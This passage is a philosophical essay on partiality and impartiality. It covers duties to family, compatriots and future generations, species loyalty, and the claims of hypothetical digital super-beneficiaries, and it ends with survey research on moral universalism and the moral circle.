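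Peter Singer's best-known argument for demanding more starts with a child drowning in a shallow pond. You clearly ought to wade in, even if it ruins your clothes. Singer argues that donating to famine relief is also a duty, because it too can save a life at a modest cost. His critics answer that the child in the pond is nearby, that you can see who needs help, and that nobody else can provide it. Singer denies that these differences matter.

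Suppose you come across Singer's drowning child on your way to make an urgent donation that would save two lives. Many people think you should stop for the child, even though you would save fewer lives. If they are right, the duty to rescue someone in an emergency is stronger than the general duty to help, and his example shows less about charity than he thinks. It still doesn't follow that people may give nothing.

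Repeated emergencies cause a different problem. A person who had to save a drowning child from one pond after another would eventually have no life outside rescue work. One solution is to let the prerogative grow as his past sacrifices add up, while still requiring him to save a life when he can do so with almost no sacrifice.

Ten to one is also much stricter than ordinary morality. In *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, Mogensen considers a parent who could buy her child an expensive present, or buy a cheap one and give the difference to children in extreme poverty. Most people would allow either choice, so they permit her, but don't require her, to weigh her own child's welfare hundreds or thousands of times as heavily as an unrelated child's.

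A ratio of this size would not protect Earth from the expansionists. A star might support roughly 10²⁶ lives, and if creating them counts as a benefit to be weighed against the traditionalists' losses, eight billion people could not keep the Sun for themselves even if each counted for a thousand. The traditionalists would need a limit on how much they can be required to sacrifice, however much others stand to gain. Some philosophers accept such a limit for extreme sacrifices, holding for example that nobody has to accept being tortured to death, even to save many lives. The traditionalists would have to show that losing their home world is a loss of that kind, or deny that failing to create a happy life deprives anyone of anything.

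### Nations and assigned responsibility

MacIntyre thinks loyalty to a community comes before impartial judgement. He argues that people learn morality from a particular community, and that its rules are worth following because of the good they do in that community's life. A person cut off from the community would struggle to remain a moral agent. He concedes that patriotism is dangerous, because a patriot must place something about her nation beyond criticism. His argument also moves too quickly from where people learn morality to what they owe. Pupils who learn arithmetic from a teacher may owe her gratitude, but they can still use arithmetic to find her mistakes.

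David Miller, a political theorist, gives nations a more practical role. A nation's members believe they belong together and share a history, and this helps explain why they will pay for the schools and hospitals of compatriots they have never met. Goodin agrees that institutions should respect national feelings where they exist, but objects that Miller gives no reason why people should have such feelings and no argument against extending them to the whole world.

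Goodin begins his own account by observing that the law, in several respects, lets a government be less careful about harming its own citizens than about harming foreigners. It may conscript citizens living abroad, but not foreigners living within its borders. It may divert a river at the expense of its own people downstream, but not if the river flows on into another country. This is puzzling if nationality simply makes our duties stronger, because a government would then have to take more care not to harm its own citizens.

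Goodin considers whether a nation resembles a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits, and concludes that membership must rest on something else. A club run for mutual benefit would admit foreign workers who had contributed for years, and it would expel people born with disabilities so severe that they could never contribute more than they received. Countries often exclude those workers, and they rightly keep the disabled citizens.

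Goodin explains duties to compatriots, like parents' duties to their children, as general duties assigned to particular people. If a hundred bathers all swim out to rescue one man, they will get in each other's way and several may drown, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Hospital patients likewise do better with a doctor of their own than with a small fraction of every doctor's time. He thinks borders similarly match each person with a state that must protect them.

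Few patriots would welcome this model's consequences. Under it, all states share responsibility for a refugee, just as all the doctors share responsibility for a patient whom a clerical error has left off every doctor's list. A state with too few resources to look after its people should receive more, or have its borders redrawn. Goodin concludes that, as the world now stands, putting compatriots first is often wrong, and perhaps usually wrong. His model implies that, if the cosmic endowment were divided, each group should receive resources in proportion to the needs of the people in its care, regardless of what territory their ancestors had claimed.

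Goodin's appeal to efficiency may explain much of what governments owe their citizens, but it works less well for families. A lifeguard can hand over to a stronger swimmer without losing anything that matters to the job, but a father who handed his daughter over to a more capable father would have misunderstood his relationship to her. Something like Scheffler's view seems necessary to explain what parents owe their children.

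### The comparison with racial preference

If people may favour compatriots they have never met, a racist can ask why he may not favour his own race. The philosopher Paul Gomberg accepts the comparison and concludes that favouring compatriots is no more justified than racism.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed four conditions that a group must meet to create special duties among its members. Members must regard the duties as special to the group, as owed personally to one another, and as part of a wider concern for each other's well-being. The group's practices must also show equal concern for every member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a white supremacist organisation could meet all of these conditions. Perhaps its members would have duties to one another, and their duties to everyone else would always outweigh them, but it is hard to see why a joint commitment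 to mistreating people should create any duties.

A more promising approach is to look at what the group is for. Abizadeh and Gilabert's point that abusive relationships create no special duties could also apply to relationships built on injustice. That would exclude the supremacists, but perhaps not someone who bore no ill will towards other races and simply preferred to help people of his own.

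Kolodny's emphasis on shared history helps with this milder case. Mogensen reports Kolodny's point that people who have never met, such as soldiers who fought in the same war, can have reason to favour one another because of a common history or situation. Skin colour alone gives people no such history. People persecuted for their colour do share one, which would support solidarity among them but not racial preference in general. Compatriots usually share institutions and a past, so they have a stronger claim on one another than members of a race as such, though a weaker one than friends. But a ruling caste also has a shared history, so a preference based on shared history must still pass the test of justice.

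### Whether ties weaken with each generation

People who may favour their own children may presumably favour their grandchildren too, though less strongly, and their great-grandchildren less strongly still. This might justify caring less about people the later they live, which most moral philosophers reject. Economists who weigh present costs against future benefits often use a formula from Frank Ramsey:

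*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the lowest rate of return at which a project is worth its cost to the present generation, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how much we mind inequality between richer and poorer times. The controversial term is *δ*, the rate at which we discount people's welfare simply because it comes later. In their work on climate change, William Nordhaus set *δ* at 1.5% a year and Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1%. Stern chose a rate above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out.

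Mogensen asks whether weakening family ties could justify a positive *δ*, which he calls discounting for kinship. Derek Parfit objected that such a discount can't continue at a constant rate. Kinship adds something to the concern we owe everyone, so as it fades, our concern for our descendants should fall towards, but not below, what we owe a living stranger. At 1.5% a year, the weight on a person's welfare falls to 1/1,710 after 500 years. Anyone who applied that discount would have to value a benefit to one of their own people today above the same benefit to each of 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen finds that degree of clan loyalty excessive, and suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500. At a constant 1.5%, it would fall below that floor in a little over 400 years.

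A discount rate that falls over time can make plans inconsistent. One generation may adopt a policy while foreseeing that later generations will want to reverse it, even if nobody learns anything new. Mogensen thinks this isn't irrational, because later generations are different people with different children to care about.

A harder problem is that discounting for kinship applies only to one's own descendants. A Norwegian with no relatives in Bangladesh has no family reason to prefer Bangladeshis alive today to those who will live there in 2300. Mogensen tries to solve this by considering what everyone now alive has reason to do together. He imagines that three people are drowning, one child from each of two mothers and a stranger to both, and that the mothers can jointly save two of them. Neither mother has a special reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they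 seem to have most reason to save their own two. In the same way, people alive today may together have more reason to care about the next generation, which consists of their children, than about later ones. The analogy is attractive, though Mogensen leaves open whether humanity can have reasons as a group.

Discounting for kinship does little to strengthen the traditionalists' case against the expansionists. At a weight of 1/500, the 10²⁶ lives that one star might support would still count as much as 2 × 10²³ lives today. Mogensen himself concludes that concern for a large enough future population could outweigh everything else, and that present people may have to make very great sacrifices for it.

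### Wanting traditions to continue

Partiality can also be a reason to care about the future. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that philosophers have relied too heavily on a general duty of beneficence towards people who don't yet exist, and that what we already value gives us reasons too. Valuing a language, a science or a religion normally involves wanting it to survive, and it can survive only if there are people to carry it on. He had earlier asked readers to imagine learning that Earth would be destroyed thirty days after their deaths. They would live just as long, but he thinks many of their activities, such as the search for a cure for cancer, would come to seem pointless.

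These reasons don't fade steadily with each generation as kinship does. A monk may care as much about whether someone will sing the evening prayers in a thousand years as in fifty. Satisfying these reasons also takes much less than the expansionists want. The monastery needs enough monks to keep going, and a trillion more would do little to fulfil the monk's hopes.

But a tradition's future members may not want it. A language can die out because its speakers' children prefer another, without anyone being wronged. The monk has a reason to teach the prayers well and keep the building in good repair, so that his successors have a real chance to continue. He would need a different argument to justify forcing them to continue, since the value he finds in the tradition presumably depends on people singing willingly.

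### Favouring and harming

A right to favour your own people is dangerous if nothing else limits it. Suppose you may save your own life instead of two strangers' lives. If killing is no worse than letting die, you may also kill the two strangers to save yourself. Shelly Kagan objected to Scheffler's original prerogative because it had this implication. To avoid it, people who accept such a prerogative must add a separate duty not to harm.

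They must then explain why avoiding a loss to yourself can justify not helping a stranger but can't justify harming one. Some philosophers let personal losses count a little against both the duty to help and the duty not to harm. Suppose killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 100 others. If it would also save your life, the threshold might fall to 90, but saving your life could never justify the killing by itself. Others say benefits to yourself should make no difference.

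Special ties seem to affect which harms are permissible. Many people think you may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but not if the one is your own child. Mogensen uses this case against Parfit, who held that special relationships make no difference where grave harms are concerned. The case shows that you can have an extra reason not to harm your own child, but not that you may push a stranger in front of the trolley to save that child. Scheffler notes that some people would permit a parent to violate a stranger's property rights to get something a child badly needs, but he describes this as more controversial.

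MacIntyre goes much further on behalf of nations. If two communities need the same scarce resource to survive, he thinks patriotism requires a willingness to go to war for it. Goodin thinks the ordinary rule between countries is nearly the reverse. We have a strong duty not to make foreigners worse off and a much weaker one to help them. By that rule, the traditionalists could spend their wealth on their own shrines while strangers went without, but they could not seize a neighbour's planet to build more. If animals count morally too, painful slaughter on the traditionalists' farms harms outsiders, and loyalty to a way of life would not excuse it.

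The rule is harder to apply to things that nobody owns. A group that claims an empty galaxy takes nothing from anyone's home, but it leaves less for everyone who comes later. It has harmed the latecomers if they already had a claim to a share, and otherwise it has only failed to benefit them.

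## Favouring humans over animals and digital minds

Loyalty to the human species is the hardest group preference to assess. It covers about eight billion people, nearly all strangers to one another, and leaves out animals that can suffer as badly as some of those people. Critics call it speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species, and compare it to racism. Yet almost everyone has it, including many people who reject every other group preference. Unlike animals, digital minds, which would run on computers, might be able to argue with us about it.

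### Williams on the human prejudice

Bernard Williams thought a husband needed no impartial reason to save his wife, and he took a similar view of our concern for other humans. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he notes that when we hear of human beings in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. He finds it unsurprising that humans matter more to us, since we are human. This doesn't commit us to thinking that humans matter more from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view.

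A racist might say the same about his race. Williams replies that racists have rarely treated "he's black" as enough of a reason. When challenged, they falsely claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, and these claims helped to keep the racist system going. People who favour humans don't usually rely on such claims. Williams concedes that this doesn't clear them of prejudice, since a prejudice might be so deep that nobody can say what supports it.

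Williams's argument is stronger when he applies it to his critics' own view. Peter Singer thinks killing a human is usually worse than killing an animal because humans have greater self-awareness, rationality and similar abilities. Williams asks why those abilities should count if being human does not. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, since we also value that. If they count because the world is better for containing them, the critics are relying on the universe's point of view after all.

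Suffering is a harder case for Williams, because a burn hurts a pig whether or not any human cares. The New York Review of Books explains that Singer uses "the point of view of the universe" as a metaphor for people's ability to care equally about all sentient beings.

Williams doubts that people have this ability. He says that anyone who took on all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and would destroy the planet to end it. Singer answered in 2009 that an impartial observer would take in everyone's pleasures too, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect such an observer to want everyone dead. Grau (2016) quotes this reply in *A Sensible Speciesism?* and thinks it misses the point, because no sane and decent person could bear so much suffering, however much joy came with it. He may be right about how it would feel, but impartial concern may not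 require feeling everyone's pain, since a hospital manager can set fair priorities for thousands of patients without feeling theirs.

### Benevolent alien rulers

Williams thinks the only question about animals is how we should treat them, because they can't discuss it with us. He therefore imagines alien visitors who can. They are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much loyalty to a species or a culture leads to instability and injustice. They plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

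Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to humanity, much as a small nation appeals to its identity when a larger one tries to absorb it. He argues that we already have this ethical idea and use it whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We don't need to spell it out, because no other species on Earth can appeal to a loyalty of its own.

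In a harsher version of the case, Williams supposes the aliens conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. People who want purely impartial principles might have to agree, and if they hesitated, they couldn't be sure their reluctance wasn't another prejudice. For Williams, the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

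Grau quotes Singer as answering, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge would ever find no alternative to removing humanity. But if removal were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would side with the aliens. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu says people could still resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this abandons the search for a moral justification.

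The harsher case doesn't isolate loyalty to the species, because most people would presumably also object if the aliens planned to remove some other intelligent species to improve the universe. Resistance therefore seems right partly because people believe that nobody may kill innocent beings to improve the world, a belief that would protect Martians as well as humans. The milder case, in which the aliens only want to reform us, is better evidence for Williams, though people might resist any ruler who took over their lives without their consent. Williams shows that loyalty to humanity is coherent, but he leaves open how much it can justify, as does Grau, who defends him.

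### Is species like family or like race?

The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan accepts that some relationships justify partiality, but in *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005) he doubts that belonging to the same species is one of them. Most people think the tie between parent and child matters in itself, while hardly anyone thinks it matters that two creatures are both animals. McMahan considers shared species most similar to shared race, because it is a purely biological relation that requires neither personal contact nor shared values.

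McMahan considers humans with such severe cognitive impairments that their mental abilities and potential are no greater than an animal's. Most people think these humans have a higher moral status than any animal. If that status rests on a special tie among humans, visiting Martians would have no reason to recognize it. They could treat these humans as we treat animals, except that they should respect other humans' feelings about them, just as they should respect our feelings about our pets. People who believe in the higher status usually think everyone should respect it, so a special tie alone can't explain their belief.

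Grau replies that Williams isn't using the biological concept of a species. Savulescu imagines that we discover half the people we know are made of silicon. He expects that we wouldn't much mind, and concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau thinks we would still regard them as human in the everyday sense, which is the sense Williams needs. This reply weakens the comparison with race, but it also makes it harder to exclude others from the group. If people made of silicon can be human in the sense that matters, a digital mind that thought and lived as we do might be too.

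McMahan also thinks the preference does more harm than good. In *The ethics of killing* (2003), he compares the relatively few impaired humans who benefit from it with the vast number of animals that people kill for food and fur or use to test cosmetics. This is a strong argument against indifference to animals but a weaker one against loyalty to humans as such, because someone can rescue a human before a pig and still think it wrong to raise pigs in misery. Williams himself says that critics of speciesism quite often have a point about particular policies.

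### Persons and possible persons

Perhaps most people aren't speciesists. Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, argues that they hold a different view, which he calls modal personism. In a lecture described in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he used the example of Superman, who belongs to another species but whom nobody thinks matters less. On this account, people favour persons, roughly beings with self-awareness and a sense of their own future. "Modal" means that the higher status extends to anyone who could have been a person, such as a child whose brain was damaged at birth, but not to a pig, which could never have been one.

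McMahan replies in *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015) that a person can survive a severe brain injury, but this is quite different from saying a person could have begun life without the genes for a brain capable of a person's mental life. If he is right, Kagan's view leaves out some of the people it was meant to include.

Singer's response, *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), presents the view as one about species whose typical adults are persons, and notes that natural law theorists have long defended something similar. McMahan had already argued against judging individuals by what is typical of their kind. If every human deserved hell because of original sin, except for one woman whom God had created without it, a just God would judge her by her own condition rather than everyone else's.

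Kagan also questions Singer's principle that we should give equal weight to similar interests. In an abstract in GREEA's *New paper of F. Jaquet*, François Jaquet treats the criticism as a dilemma. On one reading, the principle has counterexamples. For instance, many people would relieve an innocent person's pain before a torturer's. On the other, the principle allows for morally relevant differences, and Singer's argument assumes that species isn't one of them, which is what he set out to prove.

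None of this helps someone who wants humans to come first in a future with digital minds. A digital mind could be a person, and personism would then give it the same status as a human.

### Beings that gain more from the same resources

The philosopher Robert Nozick invented the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, which tells us to produce the greatest total well-being. The monster always gains more from our sacrifices than we lose, so utilitarianism seems to require us to sacrifice everything to it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that such beings could exist, assuming that a suitably designed computer can be conscious. They define these "super-beneficiaries" as beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human.

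One path is copying, since with enough hardware digital minds could multiply as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as humans would in several centuries. An EA Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this makes digital minds more numerous but doesn't make each one more efficient. The objection is fair, and the greater efficiency has to come from each mind needing fewer resources to live. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. The post adds that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds would need fewer resources.

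Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than humans, or perhaps millions. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Faster thinking would take more hardware, and at moderate speeds the cost would rise roughly in proportion to the speed. But a single digital mind could keep using money to buy more life, whereas a human who is already rich gains little from another million dollars.

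Engineers might also widen the range of pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal can increase its number of offspring nearly as much. A designed mind could feel pleasures as intense as our worst pains, without growing bored of them. The EA Forum post expresses doubt that anyone can compare the intensity of pleasures in different minds, and suggests that every conscious mind's greatest pleasure may be equally intense. A commenter replies that one could copy a human brain and strengthen its feelings step by step, which would make at least some comparisons possible.

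If well-being consists in getting what you want, it can be produced with even fewer resources. A designer could create a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would say that satisfying such an odd preference does nobody any good. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could instead want love, knowledge and achievement, and find close equivalents of these in virtual reality using few resources.

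It would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most well-being for the resources they use. If well-being grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, the greatest total would come from vast numbers of tiny minds, and insects might already matter more in total than humans. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would be best.

Suppose a unit of resources adds 1 unit of well-being when a human uses it and 120 when digital minds do. Moving that unit from a human to digital minds adds a net 119. Transfers between humans usually stop increasing well-being, because people who have plenty gain little from more. But if every extra unit can run another copy of a digital mind, the gain may not shrink, and transfers would keep increasing well-being until humans had nothing left. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under simple utilitarianism, we should hand over everything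 and let humanity perish, unless humans are still useful for something.

### Whether to create them

Whether to create super-beneficiaries is a separate question from what we would owe them once they exist. A couple may decide not to have a child because they can't afford one, but that reason wouldn't justify refusing to feed a child they already have.

The expansionists would regard a universe full of super-beneficiaries as an enormous good, and the failure to create one as a catastrophe. Shulman and Bostrom contrast this view with the philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument, in his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, that humans have a moral reason to oppose the creation of posthumans, beings with greater moral status, power or potential for well-being than humans have. Agar reasons that posthumans would have the stronger claim to scarce resources, and that humanity would suffer as a result.

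This argument is not hypocritical, since people often refuse to make promises that would be too demanding to keep. But it implies that humans would have the weaker claim if posthumans existed, so it can protect humans only as long as nobody creates any posthumans. The reason it gives is also agent-relative, at least in its safest form, so it would not persuade someone who cares equally about all possible lives.

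Agar's supporters could resist that person by adopting the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Shulman and Bostrom answer that the slogan, taken strictly, gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Our policies affect which people are born, so those who inherit a damaged climate might not otherwise have existed. The EA Forum post points out that one can reject the strict view and still think it neutral to create happy beings. The climate example shows that we should care how well future people live, but not that we should create as many of them as possible.

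People focused on preventing suffering would worry that a technology that produced happiness very efficiently might produce misery just as efficiently. Shulman and Bostrom think preventing such misery justifies some loss to humans. They also think anyone unsure about the ethics of creating lives should set aside at least some resources for existing humans.

Creators of digital minds might design them to be glad that humans keep their property. Many people would object to engineering human children in this way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers must choose some preferences because digital minds have no natural default, and that a well-designed mind need not have hidden wishes that conflict with the ones it was given. This answers the worry about inner conflict but doesn't show that the arrangement is fair, since someone can cheerfully accept an unfair share.

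### What they would be owed

Once super-beneficiaries exist, the debate about whether to create happy beings is no longer relevant, because these beings already have needs. People who reject utilitarianism still have a problem, because even if they think nobody has to give away everything they own, they usually believe that a government should treat those under its care equally.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss a basic income as a way to support people who lose their work to AI. Suppose a country has 10 million humans and $200 billion a year to distribute equally. A human needs $10,000 a year to survive and a digital mind needs $100. These figures are invented to show how the problem arises.

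| Digital minds | Equal payment | What it buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $20,000 | Humans have twice what they need. |
| 10 million | $10,000 | Humans barely survive. |
| 90 million | $2,000 | Humans cannot survive, and digital minds have 20 times what they need. |
| 1.99 billion | $100 | Digital minds barely survive. |

If the digital population doubled every month, it would grow from 10 million to 1.99 billion in less than eight months. New workers normally add to tax revenue, but competition among copies could push wages down towards what a digital mind needs to survive, leaving little income to tax. Humans would fare no better if the government spent its money to buy the most years of life, because the $100 that supports a digital mind for a year would support a human for less than four days.

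The EA Forum post replies that unequal payments can be fair. Many countries pay disabled people extra because they need more, and few people consider this unfair. By the same reasoning, the government could pay each human $10,000 and each digital mind $100. This answers the charge of discrimination well, but it only postpones the shortage. After paying the humans, the government could support a billion digital minds, and any further copies would have to go without or be paid out of someone else's share.

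Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on reproduction. They suggest that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably set quotas or require parents to put up enough money for each child in advance. If people could copy themselves before an election, we might make them share one vote with their copies. Limits we would accept for humans with these powers may also be acceptable for digital minds, but they work only if governments introduce them before the population explodes.

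### Can humans claim a privilege?

Humans might appeal to their bargaining power to justify keeping more than an equal share. Some contractarian theories, which base morality on terms the parties would agree to, could entitle humans to a large share while humans were much stronger than digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this argument comes close to "might makes right". It would also stop helping humans as soon as digital minds became stronger.

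An appeal to species loyalty avoids this problem, but Shulman and Bostrom ask how it would differ from a doctrine of racial supremacy. They note that some digital minds might differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, so treating them differently from us need not be unjust. That reasoning would not apply to a precise computer copy of a human brain. They endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The EA Forum post points out that someone could accept this principle and still deny that anything without biological neurons is conscious.

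People could instead favour members of their own community. Such ties are easier to defend than species loyalty, but they can include digital minds and exclude most humans. A woman might work with the same digital adviser for twenty years and never meet anyone from Mongolia. If shared history justifies partiality, she has more reason to favour the adviser than a Mongolian stranger. Copying makes it less clear whom she should favour, since a copy of the adviser made this morning would remember all twenty years.

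Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that leaves humans a tiny share of a vastly richer world. They compare it to the support societies give to elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The compromise seems easier to defend than a claim that humans matter more, because it rests on protecting those who already exist. The traditionalists could also appeal to the ordinary duty not to drive anyone from their home, which applies whatever the occupant's species.

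### Hong's defence of humanity

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, looks for a theory on which replacing humanity would make the world worse, even if well-being is the only thing that matters. Hong assumes for the sake of argument that super-beneficiaries are possible, but notes that some philosophers doubt that more subjective time means more well-being.

Most theories imply that it would be better to replace one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries who each have a hundred times as much well-being. Repeating the exchange would eventually leave no humans. Giving extra weight to the worst-off individuals doesn't prevent this, because each exchange removes a human and adds ten beings who are better off.

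Hong's solution is to give extra weight to the worse-off group. The value of the world is

*O* = *g*(*w*ₛ) + *g*(*w*ₕ)

where *w*ₛ is the total well-being of the super-beneficiaries, *w*ₕ is that of the humans, and *g* is a function that rises more slowly as a group's well-being increases. Suppose that *g* is the square root and that super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans. If humans receive *x* per cent of the resources, the value is √(1000(100 − *x*)) + √*x*, which is highest when *x* is about 0.1. If *g* is a logarithm, the best division is half each.

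The theory thus gives humans some resources, but the amount depends heavily on the choice of *g*. The square-root version also gives them little protection, because under its formula, giving everything to the super-beneficiaries would reduce the value of the world by only about 0.05%.

Concern for groups can also conflict with concern for the worst-off people. Hong imagines a few wealthy royals and a population whose lives are barely worth living. If that population is large enough, its total well-being exceeds the royals', so the royals count as the worse-off group. The theory may then prefer creating one more royal with a mediocre life to doubling the well-being of everyone in the large population. Hong considers other ways to measure a group's well-being, but is also prepared to accept this result for the sake of human survival.

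The theory also needs a definition of a group. If each individual is a separate group, or if everyone belongs to one group, the theory again supports replacing humanity. A society could also create a new group, for example by slightly oppressing its bald members. Because *g* rises more slowly at higher levels, two groups with almost 500 units each can have more total value than one group with 1,000, so the oppression would seem to improve the world.

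Hong blocks this by treating worlds that contain different groups as incomparable. The oppression then makes the world neither better nor worse, which Hong admits is an unsavoury result. The same rule makes a world of humans alone incomparable with one that humans share with super-beneficiaries. Hong's theory therefore implies that humans should not hand over everything to super-beneficiaries who already exist, but it can't determine whether creating such beings would make the world better or worse.

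## How far people's concern extends, and whether reflection would unify it

Most people neither treat everyone alike nor ignore strangers. Graham, Waytz and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle* that most of us think we should care more about those close to us but also extend our concern as far as we can. People settle this conflict in very different ways, and researchers have tried to measure the differences with surveys and experiments. If the differences would disappear with enough reflection, everyone would eventually want the same future, and there would be no need to divide it between cosmopolitan and parochial values.

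### Preventing harm and sharing wealth

Bai, Gauri and Fiske (2021), in *Cosmopolitan morality trades off in-group for the world, separating benefits and protection*, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 5,772 people in the United States, Guatemala, Colombia, Spain, the United Kingdom, Germany, China and Japan. They narrowed 81 statements down to nine, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Five are about sharing wealth, such as the statement that citizens should accept a lower standard of living if this makes the world more equal. The other four are mostly about harm, such as the statement that a terrorist attack abroad is as bad as one at home.

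Bai and her colleagues counted people as cosmopolitan if their average score was above the midpoint of 3.5. By that measure, 95% were cosmopolitan about harm (average score 5.27) but only 46% about sharing wealth (3.39). Average scores on sharing ranged from 2.93 among Americans to 4.01 among Spaniards. Japan had the lowest average on harm, but at 4.55 it was still above the midpoint.

The scores also predicted some choices. Each participant divided a dollar between the international education charity Teach for All and its counterpart in their own country. People gave about four cents more to the international charity for each extra point on the sharing scale. People with higher scores on the harm scale were less willing to push an immigrant in front of a runaway trolley to save five of their fellow citizens.

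The gap between 95% and 46% is hard to interpret because most of the statements about wealth involve giving something up, whereas the statements about harm only involve judging whether two events are equally bad. Someone can sincerely believe that a bombing abroad is as bad as one at home and still refuse to pay a tax to prevent it. The survey shows that nearly everyone will say that harm to foreigners matters as much as harm at home, but not that they would give up as much to prevent it.

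### Splitting money between friends and strangers

Suppose you have $100 to divide between one of your neighbours and a randomly chosen American. They are equally rich, and neither will find out who sent the money. You can't keep any of it, so your choice shows how you distribute your generosity, not how generous you are. In *Moral Universalism*, Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2021) gave 6,591 Americans 16 choices of this kind, replacing the neighbour with a colleague, a relative, someone of the same religion, and so on. On average, people gave about $62 to the member of their own group.

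The money was imaginary, so the team ran a separate test in which some choices had real payouts. People's choices with imaginary money matched their choices with real money a week later about as well as one round of real-money choices matched another.

People who favoured one of their groups tended to favour the others too. Differences in how much people favoured their own groups overall explained 31% of the variation in the answers, while differences between the groups explained only 8%. Enke and his colleagues conclude that universalism, their name for treating strangers and one's own people alike, is a fairly general trait. But another 36% came from particular people's attitudes to particular groups. A man may be devoted to his church and indifferent to his neighbours, so people with parochial values can differ in which groups they favour as well as in how strongly they favour them.

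In *Universalism* (2025), Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden report a similar survey of 63,788 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone. This time the imaginary sum was $1,000, adjusted for local incomes. People gave about 63% to the person closer to them and favoured family most. About 26% split the money equally every time, while 17% never gave the stranger more than a fifth or so.

The average share given to the more distant person ranged from around 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. But differences between countries explained only 8.4% of the variation, so most of the variation was among people within the same country. Education does not reliably make people more universalist. In rich Western countries, graduates gave strangers more than non-graduates did, but in poorer countries they gave less.

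For half the participants, interviewers added a phrase asking them to do what they thought was morally right. This lowered the share that went to the closer person by only 0.6 percentage points. If people thought of favouritism as a weakness, the reminder should have made a bigger difference. So most people who favour their own seem to think they are right to, and we can't expect partiality to fade simply because people start following their consciences.

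Enke (2023), in *Moral Boundaries*, writes that "universalists are great strangers to encounter, while particularists are great friends to have". The American survey gives this some support. Universalists in the survey gave less to local charities and more to national and global ones, and they reported having fewer friends and feeling lonelier. The survey can't show whether universalism leads people to have fewer friends or the reverse.

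### Political ideology and the moral circle

The "moral circle" is the set of beings someone considers worthy of moral concern. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies comparing the moral circles of liberals and conservatives. In one, 13,156 visitors to a research website rated how important various values were in their lives. Conservatives put more weight on national security, and liberals put more on values such as world peace. The correlations with conservatism were fairly strong, at 0.46 and −0.41. In another study, conservatives reported slightly more love for their families (a correlation of 0.065). The website's visitors were volunteers, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by about five to one.

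The best-known result comes from a study of only about 130 people. They divided a fixed number of "moral units" among 16 categories, ranging from immediate family through all mammals to everything in existence, including rocks. Conservatives gave a larger share to humans than liberals did. Participants also clicked on the ring of a diagram that best matched the extent of their moral circle, and liberals tended to click further out. Heatmaps of the clicks spread widely online, where many people took them to show that liberals care more about strangers, or even rocks, than about their own families.

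This is a misreading, since people clicked to show how far their concern reached, not where it was strongest. The fixed number of units also forced people to take from one category to give to another. When Waytz and his colleagues let about 260 people hand out as many units as they liked, the correlation between conservatism and the share given to humans fell from 0.32 to 0.14, and liberals and conservatives gave humans similar totals.

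*Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (Law, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested the popular reading in three American studies with a total of about 5,100 participants. People rated their concern for each kind of being separately, so a high rating for strangers didn't require a low one for family. Both liberals and conservatives cared most about those closest to them. *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026) reports one partial exception. The most conservative people in one sample showed no clear gap between their concern for insiders and for outsiders, but this did not recur in a later sample. Law told Dolan that ideology often explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in concern for distant beings.

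In the last of the three studies, people also divided 100 points. Liberals gave more than conservatives to plants and future generations, and slightly less to family and friends, though family and friends still came first. So people can care about distant beings without caring less about their families, but they have to choose when resources are limited.

*Moral expansiveness around the world* (Kirkland et al., 2022) notes that some people value animals and ecosystems more than human outsiders, while others do the reverse. The image of a circle also misses this variation, since it suggests that everyone's concern expands in the same order, from family to nation to humanity to animals.

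### Animals and digital minds

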